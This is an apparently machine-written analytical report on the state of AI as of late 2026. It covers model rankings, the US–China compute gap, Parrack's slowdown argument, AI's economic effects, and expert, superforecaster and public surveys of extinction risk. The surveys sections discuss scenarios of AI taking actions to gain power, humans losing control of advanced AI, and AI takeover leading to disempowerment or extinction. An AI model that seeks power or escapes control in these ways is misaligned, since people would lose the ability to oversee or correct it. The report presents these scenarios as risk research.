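No company has opened a large lead with its released models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index in late October, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. In a later issue, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November, five points above GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra has since roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

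In Epoch AI's data, the top score a year earlier was about 154. At 20 points a year, a five-point lead equals about three months of progress, and the eight-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon equals about five months.

How models rank also depends on the kind of work. GPT-6.2 Astra was 17 points behind Fable 5.2 in Epoch AI's work test, though the two nearly tied on the index. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 206 professional tasks. Astra came first but was weak at software engineering.

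A company may be further ahead or further behind in the AI race than its released models suggest. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心. OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November.

### The American lead over China

Stanford HAI (2026) counted 50 notable AI models released by American organisations in 2025 and 30 by Chinese ones. The gap in quality is harder to measure. Mantell and Stewart report that in cybersecurity the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, performs about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this lag is a rough indication of the gap between the two countries.

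The gap in computing power is much larger. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, an analysis for Forethought, Parrack (2026) puts the current ratio at about nine to one. Parrack argues that this advantage matters more than the American lead of a few months in research. If so, the United States could slow frontier research while continuing to use AI widely.

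Parrack's argument starts with research speed. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their AI is equally capable. These numbers imply that speed rises with roughly the square root of compute, since

3.5^0.51 ≈ 1.9

An American lab could use this advantage to match Chinese research with only part of its compute and devote the rest to safety and security.

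Most of the United States' compute would still be available for other uses. If China had 1 unit of compute and the United States had 9, and each spent 0.5 on research, the United States would have 8.5 left to run AI in its economy and armed forces and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. Parrack also thinks that slowing down may be less of a disadvantage than it appears, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

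The analysis is weakest on theft. Parrack accepts that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal models or copy research methods, and that AI companies are not on course to keep out a hostile state. The modest training compute that McCandlish disclosed makes this problem worse. If a company can train a frontier model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a rival that learned its methods would need far fewer chips to match it than outsiders had assumed. Slowing down would give companies time to improve their security, but they would have to use it for that.

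Parrack's comparison of AI workforces also assumes that Chinese and American systems stay about equally capable. A rapid software explosion could end that parity, and nine copies of a weaker system might not make up for one much stronger rival. To prevent this, the United States would have to know how much compute China was spending on research, which China could hide or suddenly increase. Even with equal capabilities, several AI defenders for every attacker would offer little protection if a single successful attack could spread a deadly virus.

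America's compute lead could last for some time. New AI computing capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year worldwide, so a ninefold gap represents about 2.4 years of growth. China could close it faster by making more of its own chips or smuggling in foreign ones. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers have already moved $3 billion worth of chips through Malaysia. Parrack's case is therefore reasonable for a limited slowdown that keeps American research at least level with China's, but much weaker for a long one.

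### Output, jobs and the use of AI

The AI industry is growing very fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI's annualized revenue had tripled in a year to over $40 billion by August. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

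The two companies' revenue rates total at least $67 billion, which is still only about 0.2% of American output of roughly $30 trillion. Revenue understates the benefit to customers who would have paid more, but it also includes spending that replaced other software.

A singularity would appear in economic statistics as much faster growth. World output normally grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. The slower of the two new growth rates in Hanson's extrapolation, a doubling every three months, would make the economy 16 times as large after one year. Even a tenfold increase in the growth rate, to 30% a year, would double output in under three years. Rising revenue at AI companies is not evidence of either acceleration.

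Useful AI can raise productivity without changing the economy's growth rate for good. Suppose that it saves a fifth of the time on a quarter of all work. Output per hour then rises by

1 / (1 − 0.25 × 0.2) − 1 ≈ 5%

This gain would equal two or three years of ordinary productivity growth, but it would happen only once unless AI kept taking on more work or doing it better.

Hong and colleagues think their test helps to explain why AI's economic effect lags behind its benchmark scores. A person still has to check and repair work that meets 65% of the requirements, so most of the savings come only when AI can do the whole task. In a January 2026 usage study by Anthropic, Claude's success rate fell as tasks became longer, which is consistent with this explanation. The need to complete whole tasks could also make the change abrupt, because AI might reach the required standard on many of them within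 a short time.

The American job market has weakened but not collapsed. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the earlier trend would predict. The layoff count omits people whom companies didn't hire because of AI, and it may include cuts that companies would have made anyway. But even several times as many layoffs would be a small share of the roughly 160 million jobs on American payrolls.

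By these measures society is not yet going through a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. This is only weak evidence about whether an intelligence explosion is near, since one could begin inside a few companies.

### Signs of an approaching explosion

Progress has sped up before without leading to an explosion. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A new training method can raise the rate of progress once without making it keep rising. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year depends on the latest acceleration compounding.

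Some observations would be much more likely in one of these cases than in the other, but no measurement over a short period can prove which is happening.

| What to observe | If an explosion is approaching | If progress is fast but ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| The pace over several generations of models | It keeps rising | It jumps and then holds steady |
| The effect of holding research compute constant | Progress still accelerates | Progress slows |
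| Gains in software efficiency | They outpace the growth in research effort | They fall behind it |
| Research judgement | AI chooses and corrects its own experiments | People still choose directions and find errors |

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) proposed a demanding threshold for the first row. It asked forecasters whether any two-year period before 2029 would see as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. It measured progress in effective compute, the training compute developers would have needed to reach the same capabilities without better algorithms. At the threshold rate, a year's progress at the earlier pace would take four months.

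The third row requires careful measurement, because some methods work better in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But some of that gain came from the larger training run, which would not be available if compute were constant. The company should also test its 2026 methods with the original 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods could match that result with 2.5 × 10²⁵, the relevant gain is only 2.5-fold.

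If research effort tripled over the same year, the first method would give a returns ratio of 1.10 and the second 0.83, and the threshold for an explosion lies between them. Davidson expects the real difference to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time. He wants them to publish the data so that outsiders can check.

Capability tests may become less useful just when they matter most. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research had become harder to measure as they improved.

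A slowdown of the kind Parrack proposes could provide some of the best evidence on what limits AI progress. If a company capped its research compute and its progress slowed, that would suggest chips were the main limit. If progress kept accelerating under the cap, AI labour would be making up for the missing chips, and capping compute alone would not be enough to control the pace.

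## What surveys and forecasts show

Measurements of current AI can't settle whether an intelligence explosion is coming or whether people would survive one, so some researchers have instead surveyed the opinions of AI researchers, skilled forecasters, AI company staff and the public. The answers are good evidence of what these groups believe, but much weaker evidence of how large the danger is.

### AI researchers in 2023

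*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. In October 2023 the researchers emailed 18,459 working addresses and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Each respondent answered only some of the questions.

For one question, respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would someday exist. They divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace and colleagues also gave random groups of respondents one of three direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

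| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad result of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more.

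The last row is hard to reconcile with the second. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet its median is twice as high, perhaps because a specific story is easier to imagine. If a small change in wording can double the median, the 5% figure is only a rough estimate.

About 68% of respondents thought good results were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad results at least a 5% chance. Respondents also estimated how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of 11 traits in 2043. The median estimate was below 50% for only one trait, taking actions to gain power, and the extinction argument depends on that trait more than on any other.

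The survey is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers surveyed expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem about three years after the survey. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, published a reanalysis in December 2024, but it predates the events of 2026 and so can't show how they have changed researchers' minds.

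### Expectations of an intelligence explosion

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an earlier poll, from 2012 and 2013, in which experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after high-level machine intelligence. That would usually be a slow takeoff.

Grace and her colleagues have asked about Good's feedback loop more directly. They describe an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in under five years. They then ask how likely the argument is to be broadly correct. In 2016, 232 researchers answered as follows:

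| Answer | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Quite likely | 12% |
| Likely | 17% |
| About even | 21% |
| Unlikely | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 26% |

The median answer was "about even", or 41–60%, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2023 the median researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and 80% within 30 years. The median estimates for AI vastly better than humans at everything were 10% within two years and 60% within 30.

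These answers barely changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but researchers came to expect high-level machine intelligence much sooner. In 2022 they gave it an even chance of arriving by 2060, and in 2023 they moved that date to 2047. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so it may have convinced researchers that powerful AI was closer without changing their views of what would follow.

The dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every task, the forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about automating every occupation, which is nearly the same milestone, the date was 2116. People asked to name the year when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away, while people asked for the probability by fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years.

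### Extinction mixed with disempowerment

Most figures quoted as extinction risks also include disempowerment. Someone who fears AI will kill everyone and someone who fears it will rule over a living population could both answer 10% to the direct questions in the 2023 survey, and nobody could tell their answers apart. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that "doom" can mean several things, but also describes the 14.4% mean as the risk of extinction alone.

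The difference could be large. Greenblatt guessed that extinction would follow about a quarter of AI takeovers. If all of the 14.4% referred to takeovers and his guess were right, the risk of extinction would be

0.25 × 14.4% = 3.6%

This shows only that the same survey result is compatible with very different views about whether people would survive. It isn't a better estimate of what the researchers believed, since they may have disagreed with Greenblatt.

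### Who answers and in what form

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered nearly the same question as the AI researchers. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. People who choose to attend a discussion of existential risk are probably more worried than most. The audience also chose from ranges instead of writing a number, the wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the two surveys.

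Grace and colleagues tried to avoid this kind of self-selection by keeping their invitations vague and offering $50 to take part. They checked whether the 15% who responded differed from the rest and found no large effect. But respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of very capable machines gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. This may be because thinking about the danger makes people more worried, or because people who are already worried think about it more.

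The answer format can affect risk estimates more than the choice of respondents. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI in different formats. Those who first saw the odds of some rare events gave estimates nearly a million times lower. Few people have practice telling a risk of one in a hundred from one in a million, so they may just pick a number that sounds small.

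### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, has compared experts with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Their advantage persisted over several years, so it wasn't just luck.

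In 2022 the institute held an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. *Expert Opinion*, a summary of such forecasts, describes four months of structured discussion with financial rewards for persuading opponents. The gap between the two groups' forecasts hardly changed. In the institute's own report, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Individual estimates varied far more, from about one in a million to 37%, even without the highest and lowest 5% of answers.

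A follow-up by the institute, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), examined why debate has so little effect. It brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. After weeks of discussion, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The two sides understood each other's arguments reasonably well but started from different assumptions. The sceptics gave more weight to how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group gave more weight to what AI could do if it became more capable than people.

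They also looked for events before 2030 that might bring their forecasts closer. Even one of the best they found would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. But over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of AI causing extinction or other very severe harm, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon very powerful AI would arrive, and AI progress since then has given the sceptics reason to reconsider.

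### Why a good forecasting record doesn't settle it

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were soon settled, such as whether a government would fall within a year. They could compare each forecast with the result and learn from their mistakes, which they cannot do with forecasts of human extinction.

A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If humanity survives until 2100, a 3% forecast of extinction by then gets a penalty of 0.0009, and a 0.38% forecast gets 0.000014. If humanity dies out, nobody is left to work out the scores. A forecaster who cared only about their score should therefore put the risk of extinction at zero.

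Survival would also tell us very little about which group was right. It has a probability of 97% if the experts are right and 99.62% if the superforecasters are, so seeing it happen would favour the superforecasters only slightly:

0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03

If humanity faced 100 separate dangers, each as likely as this one, the chance that none of them happened would be 68% by the superforecasters' estimate and 5% by the experts', so the outcome would be a real test of the two estimates. They can't be tested this way with only one outcome to observe.

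Forecasting records on shorter-term questions about AI don't clearly favour the superforecasters either. In the 2022 tournament, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups were badly wrong, though the experts less so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in the institute's late 2025 survey, AI's benchmark results again exceeded most forecasters' short-term expectations.

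A group with a better record on AI was much more worried. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that its participants' median forecasts of AI research benchmarks were mostly accurate. Three quarters of them put the chance of extremely bad results above 10%. But many were junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community, and predicting next year's test scores doesn't prove that they can predict what a superintelligence would do.

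### The 2026 forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, covers answers from April and May. It defines AGI as affordable AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional in the top tenth on at least 90% of the useful tasks.

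The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median of 2047. The popular summary "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the condition. Taking it into account, the chance of agreement by 2050 is roughly

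0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

Superforecasters, who had been more cautious than the experts about timing, now expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the experts said 2030. Both groups expected that by the end of 2026, the longest tasks AI could complete at that success rate would be ones that take people three to four hours. METR reported a result of three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

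The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts gave a 35% chance that the impact would reach level 9 or 10, and superforecasters gave about 32%. Both groups had raised their average forecasts since the previous summer, the superforecasters by about twice as much. The scale measures how big a change is, not whether it is good or bad, so level 10 could mean anything from extinction to an end to disease.

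Experts and superforecasters differ less on moderate disasters than they did on extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Superforecasters evidently take the danger from AI seriously, but many of them think a large accident is much more likely than the end of humanity.

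Even people who follow AI closely often change their forecasts of when AGI will arrive. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that nearly all the tracked forecasters who revised their dates in 2025 moved them later, and that everyone who revised them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. Forecasts that change this much within a year shouldn't be given much weight for events decades away.

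### AI company staff and the public

In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

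The two groups disagreed mainly about how capable AI would become and agreed more about its consequences. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong.

Sacher and his co-authors, who include the economist Charles Jones, also put each person's answers into an economic model. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, reports the resulting median forecasts of American growth in 2030: 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. An economy growing at 17.1% a year doubles in about four and a half years. That would be extraordinary, but far slower than the growth Hanson's long-run pattern would suggest.

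Anthropic's staff have seen unreleased models, which may make them better informed. They also chose to work at an AI company and would gain financially if AI succeeds, so their optimism about AI's abilities isn't neutral evidence.

The public's most common worries are about everyday life. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, 64% feared that AI would cause job losses and 56% feared that people would become mentally dependent on it. Their most common hope was that AI would help cure diseases such as cancer.

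### Individual estimates

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, publicly agreed with him. *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He considered the current risks low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*), so his figure is about systems that don't exist yet.

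Klainerman lists two higher estimates, from Geoffrey Irving (formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI) and Marcus Williams (of OpenAI). The table shows them alongside the estimates of MIRI's leaders and Carlsmith.

| Who | Probability | Of what | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's leaders | Above 90% | Extinction | Unless governments intervene |
| Marcus Williams | 70% | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
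| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Extinction | No period given |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | Extinction | Within ten years |
| Joseph Carlsmith | Above 10% | Permanent disempowerment | By 2070 |

Hubinger's figure looks similar to Carlsmith's, but Hubinger is describing a worse event in a much shorter time. If the risk stayed at 10% in every decade, it would add up to

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

over a century, more than four times the researchers' mean of 14.4% for the same period. The real risk would probably not stay constant, since it might peak while people are learning to control superintelligence and then fall.

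Williams's 70% is a warning about what would happen without intervention, so he could consistently expect humanity to survive if governments acted. These people also do not represent AI researchers in general. Journalists are more likely to report an insider who says 70% than one who says 0.1%. These estimates do show that some people who work closely with frontier AI consider extinction a serious possibility, which is a reason to examine their arguments rather than average their numbers.

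### Whether one leader would be safer

None of these results compares a world with one clear leader to a world with several close rivals. The nearest evidence is indirect. In the 2023 survey, 73% of researchers thought AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. A single leader might reduce the first danger but increase the second.

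Researchers also disagreed about how fast AI should progress. About 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 38% said faster progress and 27% said the current speed. Grace and colleagues told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so the survey did not measure whether they thought a leading project should use its lead to spend more time on safety.

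A useful survey question about leadership in AI would have to specify who the leader was and how it got ahead. Someone might trust a coalition of governments with a large lead but distrust a company in the same position, and trust neither with an AI that nobody could switch off.
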